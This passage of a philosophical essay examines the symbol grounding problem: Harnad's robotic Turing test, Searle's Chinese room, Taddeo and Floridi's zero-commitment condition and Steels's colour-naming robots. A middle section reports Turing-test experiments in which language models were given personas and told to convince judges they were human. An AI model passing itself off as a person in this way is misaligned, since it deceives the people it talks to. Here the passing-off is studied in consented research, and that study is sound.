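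Harnad moves up the hierarchy of tests because too many theories can explain success at a narrow task. Engineers can build a chess player in many ways, so the success of one design is little evidence that people play chess like that. Fewer designs could do everything that people do. By this reasoning T5 would be the best test, but Harnad stops at T3, and he uses a thought experiment to explain why.

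In Harnad's thought experiment, someone learns that nine friends of forty years are all man-made. All nine talk and act just like other people. Three have internal workings unlike a person's, three have the right workings but synthetic materials, and three match a person molecule for molecule. Harnad expects people to agree that none of the nine could safely lose their civil rights. People have never needed to scan each other's brains before deciding that they were dealing with a mind. He grants that some details of the brain must matter, but nobody can know which, so T4 would require candidates to match details that may be irrelevant.

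The example is better evidence of what people would do than of whether the nine friends have minds. Someone could doubt that all nine have minds and still refuse to take away their rights because the risk of being wrong is too great.

### Why Searle can't do the camera's work

The man in Searle's Chinese room follows a program that passes T2 in Chinese, but he understands no Chinese. Harnad holds that this counts only against T2, and only when the candidate is nothing but a computer running a program. T2 restricts inputs and outputs to symbols, but it allows any kind of machine in between.

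In what became known as the robot reply, some of Searle's critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. They argued that the robot would understand "hamburger" because it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle answered that these critics had already given up the claim that running a program is enough for understanding, because they had added a causal connection with the world. He also imagined himself inside the robot. The camera's readings reach him as more Chinese characters, and some of the characters he hands back move the robot's arms. He follows the same kinds of rules as before and still doesn't know what any of the characters mean.

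Harnad accepts the first answer, since he doesn't think a program is enough either. He replies to the second that Searle could speak for the original computer only because he carried out every step of its program. In the robot, Searle does only the part that comes after the camera, so to speak for the whole robot he would have to do what the camera does too.

He can't do that work by following a rule book, because something has to react to light before there are any symbols to process. If he uses his own eyes, he sees the hamburger and can no longer say he is only shuffling meaningless characters. If he leaves the job to the camera, he is just one part of the system, and his ignorance doesn't show that the rest lacks understanding. When critics made this point about the original room, he could answer by memorising the rule book so that he became the whole system, but he can't absorb a camera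 in the same way.

Harnad explains the difference in terms of hardware. The same program can run on any suitable machine, including a person with a pencil, but a sensor needs the right physical properties. For the same reason, he doesn't accept a simulated robot in a simulated world as a candidate for T3. He says exchanging messages with such a robot would only be another T2.

This protects T3 from Searle's argument, but it isn't evidence that a T3 robot understands anything. If such a robot understood nothing, Searle's method could never reveal that.

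Another version of Searle's point about the camera readings still applies. The program would receive exactly the same grid of numbers from a recording as from the camera, so it is hard to see how the camera could affect what the program's symbols mean.

Honavar's answer, in *A Note on the Symbol Grounding Problem and its Solution*, doesn't depend on whether the readings are digital. Harnad had stressed analog sensory projections, which vary continuously, as the image on a retina does. Honavar replies that physicists haven't settled whether the world itself is continuous. He thinks it is essential that energy passes between the system and its surroundings, so that states of the world cause symbols and symbols cause movements.

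With a live camera, the CAT robot rolls to the cat. If we give it a recording from yesterday instead, its program runs as usual, but the robot rolls to where the cat was then. The objection is right about the program, which cannot distinguish the live numbers from the recorded ones. But the link between CAT and the cat runs through the whole robot, including its camera and wheels, so a description of the program alone leaves out most of that link.

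### A witness who is not an interpreter

T3, or the Total Turing Test (TTT), also needs someone to watch the robot and decide whether it behaves like a person. In *The TTT is not the Final Word*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1993) argued that this brings back the original problem, because T3 measures how well an observer can interpret a robot's symbols as standing for things in the world. A robot could do very well by this measure without its symbols meaning anything to it.

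Harnad replied that a good fit between symbols and the world isn't enough for T3, since even an ungrounded symbol system can fit the world under some interpretation. The robot must actually sort, name, handle and describe objects.

In T2, if the witness is a pure symbol system, the judge connects the word "toast" with toast by reading it. In T3, the robot makes that connection itself, because it can make toast and hand over the toast rather than the jam when someone asks for it. A judge who is present only observes the connection, as in the autonomy test with the CAT robot.

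T3, Harnad's robotic version of the Turing test, removes the outside interpreter from the link between symbols and things, but it still needs a human observer for part of the verdict. Harnad divides Turing's standard into two questions. The first is whether the candidate can do everything that a person can do, and the second is whether anything about *how* it does these things gives it away as a machine. He relies on people's intuitions to answer the second question, so it can't be answered without human observers, and they could be wrong.

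Fetzer is also right that the verdict doesn't settle whether the robot has a mind. He thought brain scans and similar methods could provide stronger evidence, because two systems that behave alike may work differently inside. He proposed that a sign's meaning for a system is how the system would tend to behave when conscious of the sign. Harnad objected that this left the hardest part unexplained, namely what inside the system is conscious of the sign and how it works.

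### Grounding and meaning

Harnad's papers differ in how much they claim for T3. In 1990 he wrote that once a system passes both of his tests for whether an interpretation belongs to it, the meanings of its symbols are "intrinsic to the dedicated symbol system itself". By "dedicated" he meant that the symbols are tied to particular detectors. In the 1993 paper that separated grounding from meaning, he wrote that even a robot capable of passing T3 "could fail to have any intrinsic internal meanings".

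The two statements look contradictory, but Harnad had qualified the first: "This is still no guarantee that our model has captured subjective meaning". He seems to have used "intrinsic" differently in the two papers. In 1990 it meant that the system's own abilities determine what its symbols refer to, so the symbols don't need a reader. In 1993 it meant something closer to the meaning that a person's thoughts have for that person.

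The first sense is close to grounding, and an observer can test for it, as with the CAT robot. The second is full intrinsic meaning, which includes what thinking the thought feels like, and no observer can check that.

So Harnad was still betting that grounding would give symbols meaning. In 1995 he wrote that he would accept the result of T3 on whether a system has a mind, and that if the result was wrong, nobody could ever hope to find out. He thought the same limit applied to examining the brain, because a T4 test would also compare only what observers can measure.

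T3 doesn't prove that a robot's symbols have meaning, but Harnad can reasonably reply that no other test would either. That reply weakens his case against T2, because he can't then call T2 inadequate for leaving meaning unproved. His better reason is that a pure symbol system that passes T2 still depends on a reader to connect its words with things, while a robot that passes T3 doesn't.

### Language models take the test

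The philosophers who argued about T2 had no machine that could pass it, but language models have now taken several versions of the test. In an early controlled experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), people chatted for five minutes with one partner, either a human or a machine, and then said whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people and 22 per cent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. *Who are you?* describes a much larger public game, in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. They correctly identified whether their partner was a human or a bot 68 per cent of the time overall, and 60 per cent of the time when it was a bot.

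Turing's three-party version of the test lets a judge compare the machine with an actual person, whereas a judge with only one witness has to compare it with her own idea of how people talk. Jones and Bergen released results from the three-party version in 2025 and published them with a longer follow-up study as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

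The participants in the five-minute games were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge had two chat windows side by side, one for the person and one for the machine. At the end of each round, the judge chose the witness they thought was human and explained why.

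Some of the models received a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The follow-up study had 205 participants from Prolific, who had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. If judges were only guessing, it would be 50 percent.

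| Machine | Time limit | Judge picked the machine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
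| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

ELIZA, a weak program, served as the control. A score near 50 per cent could just mean that the judges weren't paying attention, but attentive judges should spot ELIZA, and these mostly did. ELIZA still fooled about as many judges as GPT-4o did without a persona. Some took ELIZA for the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

The persona made a large difference, and people had written it. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the result, because every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and people wrote ELIZA's rules too. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) avoided most of this difficulty in a similar test in Finland, described in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They asked the model to write its own role prompt, and added only that its answers should be about as long as the human witness's.

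The researchers expected their model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail, since it had probably seen far less Finnish than English in training, and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model therefore passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance, though with so few games the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The study also had no weak chatbot as a control.

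Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games, which is a strange result for a test of indistinguishability. A judge who always reversed her first choice would have been right in those games, so something about the conversations did separate the model from people. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem, and that a judge compares a witness with her own idea of what people and machines are like. In Finland, judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human writer in 23 exchanges and were right in only 2.

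Judges were much better at recognising machines by ear. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken conversation, listeners judged human speakers to be human 87 per cent of the time in English, while the best speech system reached 38 per cent. In Chinese the figures were 70 and 37 per cent. The systems included some based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may do better. Turing excluded voices so that they wouldn't influence the verdict, but producing natural speech is one of the bodily skills that T3 covers.

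### Did T2 turn out to need T3?

Many people had expected that no machine could pass the written test, T2, without a life outside it. French argued in *Peeking behind the screen* that only something that had lived as people live, in a body essentially like theirs, could pass a rigorous T2. He concluded that T2 was too hard to be useful, and compared it with a strength test that requires people to lift a 25-tonne rock, which nobody would pass, although anyone who did would certainly be strong.

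Harnad expected something similar, though less firmly. He thought that writing letters about real things draws on the ability to deal with those things, and that perhaps no computer could keep up such a correspondence for a lifetime. For example, a computer without sensors couldn't comment on a photo or a blue object enclosed with a letter. In 2008 he added a prediction that is easier to test, that a computer alone was unlikely even to "give a good showing" if a judge asked closely about sensory experience, however much data its makers had given it in advance.

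The experiments count heavily against that prediction. In the five-minute games, questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective ways of spotting the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models' training text is full of descriptions of experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. In Finland, judges relied on signs of a body or of sensory access to the world in 14 exchanges, and did no better than chance. Judges also couldn't reliably tell LLaMa-3.1-405B, which takes only text, from a person in fifteen minutes. A defender of Harnad could say that GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 are not quite computers alone because they can also process pictures, but that objection doesn't apply to LLaMa-3.1-405B.

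Segersven and Henttonen mention some contrary evidence from an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the facts and the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Expert judges may therefore still catch a machine on subjects they know from experience. Most judges in the other experiments weren't looking for this, since they spent much of their time on small talk.

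The experiments also fall far short of the test Harnad had in mind. No correspondence with a language model has lasted forty years, and in 2008 he had already granted that programs of the time could meet Turing's five-minute figure, which he considered meaningless. He could still be right that a lifetime of letters would expose a machine without senses. But the enclosed photograph is now a poor example, because someone can scan it and send the file to a computer that has no camera but can describe the image. To perceive the blue object itself, the machine would still need a sensor at its end.

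If machines can hold convincing conversations without T3 abilities, one of Harnad's two reasons for preferring T3 becomes weaker, because he can no longer assume that a test of conversation also tests those other abilities. His other reason becomes stronger. French thought that only something with a human body and a human life could pass T2, so a pass would have been good indirect evidence that its words were connected to the world. LLaMa-3.1-405B had neither a human body nor a human life, and had learned what to say about the wind from people who had felt it.

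## How strict the demand can be: agents given no meanings in advance

The strictest version of the grounding demand, from Taddeo and Floridi's *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), rules out both meanings built in by a designer and any help from people who already have meaningful words. The people who wrote LLaMa-3.1-405B's training text are an example of such help. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight attempts to solve Harnad's problem, including his own, and concluded that all eight had given the agent some meanings in advance.

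### Three clauses

Taddeo and Floridi think an agent must work out the meanings of its symbols from scratch, by interacting with its surroundings and with other agents. They call their requirement the zero semantical commitment condition, or Z condition for short:

- The agent must not start with any semantic resources. This rules out inborn or pre-installed meanings.
- Nobody who already has meaningful symbols may give the agent semantic resources from outside.
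- The agent may have sensors, motors, algorithms and other resources of its own, provided that none of them is semantic.

Under this condition, the CAT robot may therefore have its camera and wheels. It may not have the programmer's description of a furry shape with pointed ears, because that is a built-in meaning, or the owner's labelled pictures, because those are help from outside.

This condition is meant to avoid circular explanations. A theory that explains how an agent comes to have meanings by giving it some still has to explain those. Taddeo and Floridi accepted that the eight proposals might work well in real machines, but thought that each assumed what it was supposed to explain. Their condition concerns where an agent's meanings come from, whereas Harnad's argument mostly requires that those meanings not depend on an outside interpreter now.

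They never define a semantic resource, and most disagreements about their verdicts come down to what counts as one.

### Harnad's model with a camera

To test Harnad's proposal, Taddeo and Floridi imagine an agent called PERC, which has a digital video camera and neural networks. It starts with no meanings, so at first it meets the condition. PERC stores copies of its camera images and is then meant to pick out the features that certain images share and form a category such as "quadruped animal". Taddeo and Floridi ask where that category comes from.

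If the networks learn under supervision, someone chooses the training pictures and corrects the answers. Without supervision, the networks receive only the pictures, and their units compete to respond, so similar pictures end up activating the same unit. Taddeo and Floridi object that a designer still has to build in biases and feature detectors, and that someone has to check afterwards whether the resulting groups of pictures make sense.

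The supervised version clearly breaks the second clause, and Harnad's sketch included feedback about names. The case against the unsupervised version is weaker. An observer who checks the groups learns something about the network but doesn't change it. The network needs a built-in way to compare pictures, since any two pictures are alike in countless respects, but a rule for comparing the brightness of neighbouring points contains nothing about animals. If even that rule is a semantic resource, it is hard to see which learning algorithms the third clause still allows.

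Taddeo and Floridi also consider whether PERC could do without shared features. They compare Harnad's scheme to John Locke's theory that people form the abstract idea of a horse by collecting what many horses have in common. George Berkeley objected that people have ideas only of particular horses and let one stand for the rest. PERC might similarly keep one image as its specimen. But it would still need a way to determine which other images belong with the specimen, and that a white horse represents horses because of its four legs, not its colour.

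### Rewards and fitness formulas

An agent can learn whether legs or colour matter by acting and seeing what happens. The cognitive scientist Ron Sun took this approach with his CLARION system. He borrowed from the philosopher Martin Heidegger the idea that people deal with things before they represent them. In Sun's model, an agent's concept of an object is about what it can use the object for.

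CLARION learns on two levels. On the lower level, neural networks estimate by trial and error how good each action is in each situation. The upper level turns successful actions into explicit rules, which the system can then apply more widely. The lower level uses a method called Q-learning. In its standard form, the system does an action *a* in a situation *s*, ends up in a new situation *s′*, and corrects its estimate *Q*:

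new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward for the step, and max *Q*(*s′*, *b*) is the estimate for the best action *b* available next. The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

Suppose all the estimates start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. A robot rolls onto its charger, receives a reward of 10, and the run ends. Its estimate for that last step rises to 5. On the next run, the step before that one brings no reward but leads to a situation with an estimate of 5, so its estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5, or 2.25. The value spreads backwards from the reward. If the programmer never gave a reward, every estimate would stay at zero.

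Taddeo and Floridi therefore say that what makes meaning possible for CLARION comes from outside it, because the programmer decides what the task is and what counts as success or failure. Sun had already argued that an agent's basic directedness towards things comes from its dealings with the world, shaped by innate biases. Taddeo and Floridi answered that innate biases break the first clause, and that Sun hadn't explained how the directedness arises.

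Sun also suggested that such agents could evolve. As with the mushroom foragers, a programmer would score the agents with a fitness formula, and those that do best would reproduce. The formula might award a point for each piece of food and subtract one for each collision. Taddeo and Floridi object that the programmer chooses the agents, their environment and the formula. She might even find a formula that favours agents that learn as CLARION does, but their directedness would then result from her choice.

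These objections are correct that the programmer sets the goal. But a reward of 10 for reaching the charger doesn't specify what a charger looks like. The robot has to discover which features of its camera images lead to the reward, and in doing so it works out at least part of the category. In applying the condition, Taddeo and Floridi treat a supplied goal as no better than a supplied meaning.

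### The other six proposals

The remaining proposals come from Mayo, Davidsson, Vogt, Rosenstein and Cohen, Billard and Dautenhahn, and Varshavskaya. The table gives the main reason each one failed.

| Proposal | How the agent is supposed to get meanings | What it received in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo | It groups sensory data by their use in particular tasks | The tasks that decide which groups are useful |
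| Davidsson | A vision system learns categories from observation or examples | Chosen descriptions, or examples that a person has sorted |
| Vogt | Two robots guess which objects each other's words name | Symbols that have a meaning by definition |
| Rosenstein and Cohen | A robot groups its actions by how its distance from things changes | A coordinate system for plotting distance against time |
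| Billard and Dautenhahn | Eight simulated agents imitate a ninth | The ninth agent's complete vocabulary |
| Varshavskaya | A robot learns to use words to get what it needs | Built-in drives, and a trainer who already knows the words |

The verdict on Billard and Dautenhahn is easy to accept, because their teaching agent knew the whole language from the start and nobody had explained how it came to know it. The verdict on Rosenstein and Cohen is much stricter. Their robot might record that an object is 2,000 millimetres away and, a moment later, 2,015. It compares sequences of these readings and groups those with similar shapes. When the researchers simulated 100 encounters between agents that chased or avoided each other, the sequences fell into six groups, which the researchers gave names such as "chase" and "escape".

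Taddeo and Floridi rejected this because the programmer had supplied the coordinate system and its conventions. The researchers certainly named the groups. But a robot needs only a sensor, a clock and some memory to record distances in order, and the third clause seems to allow all three.

They listed what a solution would need, including senses, some ability to form categories, communication and evolution. They left open whether anything could meet these requirements and also satisfy the Z condition, and proposed an answer two years later.

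### Action-based semantics

Taddeo and Floridi (2007), in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, suggest that an agent's first meanings are its own internal states. Turning left, for example, puts a robot into a certain state, and the robot can attach a symbol to it. They call this theory action-based semantics.

Their example is an imaginary robot called FOTOC, which moves around a laboratory and has light sensors on its sides. It contains two machines. The first moves the robot and receives its sensory input. The second has no direct contact with the laboratory and works only on the states of the first. They assign a symbol as follows:

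1. FOTOC turns left by 32 degrees, which puts the first machine into a particular state.
2. The second machine reads this state less finely than the first machine registered it. The exact angle is lost, and all that remains is what an observer would call "turn left".
3. The second machine searches its memory for the same state, or for one that it can't tell apart from it.
4. If it finds nothing, it takes an unused symbol from its stock and stores the symbol with the state. If it finds a match, it reuses the symbol it stored before.

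If *e* is the robot's interaction with the laboratory, the first machine's state is *f*(*e*) and the symbol is *g*(*f*(*e*)). A symbol is general if the second machine reads the states coarsely. For instance, if it can't distinguish left turns from right turns, it will have one symbol for both.

None of these steps depends on the robot's purpose. FOTOC would attach the same symbol to a left turn it made at random or by mistake. Taddeo and Floridi think this is how their theory meets the condition, since nobody has to give the robot a goal before it can have meanings. They compare the robot to a sunflower, which follows the sun by pumping potassium ions between its tissues and needs no semantic resources.

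They still had to explain where the rule in step 4 comes from, because a robot that picked a new symbol each time would have no stable vocabulary. They suggested that the first generation pairs states with symbols haphazardly, and that some pairings occur more often by chance. The robots then follow Hebb's rule, named after Harnad's teacher, by which a connection between two cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps activate the other. As a result, the most common pairings gradually become fixed.

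Hebb's rule might itself be a built-in bias. Taddeo and Floridi reply that the rule could evolve through local selection, a method in which agents draw energy from their part of the environment. Agents with the same feature in the same place share the energy there, and nobody ranks the whole population. If some places happen to provide more energy to agents that follow Hebb's rule, those agents will multiply there without a programmer selecting them.

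In a simulation, though, someone has to decide which places reward Hebb's rule. Taddeo and Floridi rejected Sun's appeal to evolution because the programmer chose the environment and the fitness formula, and choosing where the energy goes seems no different. Nobody makes this choice in nature, but Sun could say the same in defence of his own proposal. Taddeo and Floridi described local selection only as one possible way for the rule to arise, and reported no robot or simulation in which it had done so.

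### Can anything meet the condition?

In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) argues that no system, including theirs, can meet the condition. He holds that an agent can't use a symbol rightly or wrongly unless it has goals, and the condition seems to forbid both inborn goals and goals from outside. If FOTOC has a goal, it breaks the condition, and if it has none, its states mean no more than a sunflower's. He adds that meaningful signals probably develop in a species over many generations, and whatever an animal inherits from that process is built in.

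This objection relies more on how Taddeo and Floridi apply their clauses than on how the clauses are worded. Müller says that plants have goals but no meanings, so a goal need not be a semantic resource, and the third clause could allow it. But Taddeo and Floridi had already counted CLARION's rewards as a breach, so they can't allow goals without reconsidering that judgment.

Critics have also complained that action-based semantics ties symbols to internal states too loosely. Suppose FOTOC's first machine has four states: turning left, turning right, being in the dark and being in the light. These can be grouped in fifteen ways, five of which put turning left with being in the dark. Whichever grouping the second machine's coarse reading produces, each group gets a symbol, and by the theory's definition all these symbols are equally grounded. Evolution might eliminate the useless groupings,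 but then a symbol's usefulness would help determine its meaning, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

FOTOC also can't apply a symbol wrongly, because each symbol names whatever state produced it. And the theory gives no use for the symbols until the robots start to communicate. Taddeo and Floridi describe a later stage in which agents hear each other's symbols, and those that respond by hiding from predators or opening their mouths at the right moment live to reproduce. At that stage the symbols have a use and agents can respond to them wrongly, but in Taddeo and Floridi's account the symbols are already grounded by then.

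### Would an infant pass?

Varshavskaya's proposal used Kismet, a robotic head built at MIT with cameras, a microphone and a set of drives that it tries to keep in balance. A trainer shows Kismet a green object and says "green". She then hides the object and shows it again only if Kismet looks for it and makes a sound similar to "green". Taddeo and Floridi call this kind of teaching "not very different from uploading a lookup table".

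Parents do much the same with infants. Taddeo and Floridi reply that with people we can correctly assume an inborn predisposition to acquire language, an existing language, and a community of speakers who can pass it on, but that we are not entitled to assume any of these with an artificial agent.

If we hold an infant to the same clauses as Kismet, the infant fails. The parents supply already meaningful words from outside, which violates the second clause. The inborn predisposition may also violate the first. Someone could argue that the predisposition isn't semantic because it contains no particular words or meanings, but the same might then be true of Kismet's drives.

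Children nevertheless end up with words that mean something to them, so an agent can fail the Z condition and still have grounded symbols, and even intrinsic meaning. The condition is therefore unsuitable for testing whether a particular agent's symbols are grounded. Taddeo and Floridi sometimes use it that way, though, as when they call whatever grounding PERC's networks provide "entirely extrinsic".

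The condition that agents be given no meanings in advance makes more sense as a rule for explaining how meaning began. Infants learn words from other people, but they are not a counterexample, because nobody uses those lessons to explain how language started. The relevant test would be a group whose members all start without words, so that none can teach the others.

### The colour guessing game

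Steels built groups of this kind, and based on these experiments he declared in 2008 that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. He and his colleagues first used cameras that could turn and tilt, then dog-like robots, and later humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. A few bodies were enough for a large population of agents, because the researchers could load a different agent into the same body for each game.

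In the colour guessing game, two robots walk up to a table with coloured samples on it. At the start of the experiment they have no colour categories and no words. A game goes like this:

1. One robot becomes the speaker and the other the hearer. The speaker chooses one sample as its topic and doesn't reveal which.
2. The speaker looks for a colour category that fits the topic and none of the other samples. If it has none, it creates or adjusts a category, and can use it in later games.
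3. The speaker produces its word for the category. If it has no word yet, it invents one from random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima".
4. The hearer looks up the word, finds the category that it associates with it, and points to the sample that fits best.
5. If this is the topic, the game is a success. If the hearer has pointed to the wrong sample or doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the topic, so the hearer can learn from the mistake.

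Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, give the details for a computer simulation of the game. Three numbers describe each colour: its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between yellow and blue. A category consists of one or more units, each centred on a colour *m*. A unit responds to a colour *x* with the strength

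exp(−½ Σ ((*xᵢ* − *mᵢ*) / 10)²)

A unit's response is 1 for a colour exactly at its centre, 0.61 for a colour at a distance of 10, 0.14 at 20 and 0.01 at 30. An agent adds up the weighted responses of each category's units and assigns the colour to the category with the highest total.

Each link between a word and a category also has a strength, which starts at 0.5. After a successful game, both agents strengthen the link they used by 0.1 and weaken competing links by the same amount. After a failure, they weaken the link they used. Agents are therefore more likely to reuse a word that works, and the more agents use it, the more often it works. Steels and Belpaeme compare this to the way ants returning from food leave a scent that attracts others to the same path.

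### How far the agents' categories converged

The simulated populations usually had 10 agents. Steels and Belpaeme used measurements of 1,269 standard colour chips and showed the agents four at a time. The agents learned to tell the topic from the other three chips in nearly every game, and up to 90 per cent of their guessing games succeeded, compared with about 25 per cent if the hearers had picked at random. Some failures were hard to avoid because the speaker and hearer could put a colour near the border between two categories in different ones. Steels reports "almost total success" for a population of 20.

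The researchers also measured how much the categories differed from agent to agent, with zero meaning that all the agents had identical categories. They ran five separate populations under each of three arrangements.

| How the agents got their categories | Difference within a population | Difference between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Each learned alone to tell colours apart | 9.22–9.83 | 10.14–11.25 |
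| They learned while playing the guessing game | 0.30–0.55 | 3.83–6.08 |
| They inherited them through simulated evolution | 0.05–0.40 | 3.67–6.26 |

Agents that learned alone could tell colours apart as well as agents that also had to understand each other's words, but their categories differed from one agent to another. The agents that communicated developed very similar categories. The scores allow only rough comparisons because an agent with more categories automatically gets a lower score, so they don't show that language made the agents exactly twenty times more alike.

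The differences between populations are the best evidence for Steels's claim. All five populations saw chips from the same set through the same simulated eyes, but each settled on its own categories, so neither the designers' program nor the chips can have fixed the words' meanings in advance. Steels and Belpaeme also tried colours from photographs of natural and urban scenes. Agents that learned alone from these became more alike than they had with the chips, but still differed considerably.

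The simulation made agreement easier by having all the agents perceive colours identically. Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objected that the simulation leaves out much of the variation in how people perceive and categorise colours. The physical robots partly address this objection, because two cameras pointed at a table from different places never record exactly the same colours.

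### What the designers still supplied

The robots' designers gave them bodies, image processing, and the ability to walk and avoid obstacles. They wrote the game's script, which sets when a robot speaks, when it points, and how it interprets pointing as a reply. They also supplied the learning rules and the syllables, put the samples on the table, and decided that a game succeeds when the hearer points to the speaker's topic.

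The third clause of the Z condition covers most of this equipment, but not the measure of success. If CLARION broke the condition because a programmer decided what to reward, the guessing robots break it too. Müller makes this complaint about Steels's robots when he asks who their success is a success for. He regards them as purely syntactic devices that model part of what language does, and compares them to a model of lactation, which produces no milk.

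Taddeo and Floridi also objected that Vogt's version of the game could only spread symbols that were already grounded. They compared adding more robots to adding more people who try to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. The comparison doesn't fit Steels's robots, which have cameras as well as words. In the simulation, even agents without partners learned to tell colours apart, so the link between category and colour doesn't depend on another agent. The partner only helps the two agents come to share categories and words. Taddeo and Floridi later gave their own agents a guessing game for this purpose.

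The founding robots also meet the second clause, which forbids help from anyone who already has meaningful symbols, because none of them has such symbols at the start. In another simulation, Steels and Belpaeme replaced the agents one at a time with newcomers that knew no words. As long as the replacements weren't too frequent, the newcomers picked up the existing words and the population went on communicating. The newcomers fail the second clause, because they learned from agents that already had a vocabulary. But their words work in the same way as the founders', so testing how the agents use their symbols now couldn't show which of them meet the clause.

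Whether the designers' contributions count against Steels therefore depends on what he claims. His experiments avoid the problem he complained about in Shakey, whose designers decided what "big" and "pyramid" should mean. In the guessing game, the designers decided that words are for picking out a sample for someone else, but they didn't decide what any particular word means. This is an advance on labelled examples, although it doesn't meet the Z condition.

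### Is the problem solved?

Bringsjord (2015), in *The symbol grounding problem ... remains unsolved*, rejected the claim in his title. More recently, Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, which appeared in May 2026, argued that grounding is something living organisms achieve when they encounter the world as something that concerns them. On that view, no number of successful guessing games would be enough to ground an agent's symbols.

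Müller thinks the two sides are working on different problems. The easy one is to explain how meaning functions and to build artificial agents that can do what meaning allows people to do. The hard one is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, which for him includes the experience of understanding something. He based this division on the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between easy and hard problems of consciousness. Steels's robots contribute to solving the easy problem, the only one Müller considers at all urgent. He can't see why anyone would want to solve the Z condition's problem of getting meaningful symbols from a system with no goals.

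Even the easy problem requires more than the colour game provides. Harnad wanted names that a system can combine into descriptions, but the agents never combine "wabado" and "bolima". *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* identifies the same gap and suggests that moving from names for things to relations between symbols needs the most research. However, Steels reports further experiments in which robots developed words for spatial relations and ways to mark whose point of view they were using, and others that produced some grammar.

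Earlier in the chapter where he declares the problem solved, Steels also set his own standard, writing that a solution must explain, at least in principle, how individuals come up with meanings and choose which ones are worth expressing. His example is a drawing of a double-decker bus by a four-year-old called Monica. She put the conductor in the middle of the page, with the ticket machine, which her mother said made a loud "ping". She drew many wheels and windows, and made the windows larger towards the front, where Steels thinks she most wanted to sit. Nobody had told her which features of a bus to include. The robots came up with their own colour categories, but the researchers had already chosen colour as the thing worth talking about.

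## Whose purposes: error and goals that belong to the agent

The robots in the colour guessing game made up their own categories and words, but the researchers decided what counted as success. Any symbol that can be wrong needs a similar standard for its correct use. Suppose a system produces HORSE when it sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. Because the cow caused the symbol just as horses do, we can't tell from the cause alone whether the system mistook the cow for a horse or correctly used a symbol that means "horse or cow at night".

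The system's owner could settle the matter by saying she wants it to detect horses, but that brings back the outside interpreter. The camera and the network now connect the symbol with animals for her, but only she can say which connections are errors.

### Why causes aren't enough

On any theory where a symbol means whatever causes it, nobody can be mistaken in using the symbol, because anything that sets it off becomes part of its meaning. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the symbol's meaning threatens to turn into a list of causes joined by "or". Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984.

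The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists several kinds of cause that should not count toward what a mental symbol means. A fox in poor light, a brain tumour, or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" could trigger someone's symbol for dogs. The question poses a separate problem, because someone who thinks of a dog on hearing it has made no mistake. Even a real dog causes the symbol by way of a pattern on the retina, and a theory has to explain why the symbol stands for the dog and not the pattern.

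Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper began the modern discussion, suggested counting only what causes the symbol under normal conditions. Requiring good light would rule out the cow but not the retinal pattern, which comes between the horse and the symbol in any light. Someone also has to say which conditions are normal. An engineer can do this for a camera because she knows what the camera is for.

Fodor's own solution was to rank the causes. Cows set off HORSE only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, cows would too, but horses would still set it off even if cows never did. The symbol therefore means horses. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that Fodor's theory refers to an "intact" perceiver, presumably someone whose senses and mind are working properly. The theory would then also have to explain what counts as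 working properly.

### Edible and poisonous mushrooms

Harnad thought the problem of error would not arise if psychologists kept to their job of explaining how people sort and name things. He imagined a world containing only mushrooms and people who live by finding and eating them. One kind of mushroom is nourishing. Another looks very similar but is poisonous, though a small taste causes only mild illness.

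At first a forager can't tell mushrooms from toadstools. After getting ill a few times, he starts to call some of them "mushrooms" and others "toadstools", and tries to avoid the toadstools. He gets ill if he mistakes a toadstool for a mushroom, and goes hungry if he makes the opposite mistake. These consequences train the networks in his head until they can detect features that separate the two kinds. Harnad saw no mystery about error here, because the forager is wrong when he eats what he shouldn't or leaves what he should have eaten.

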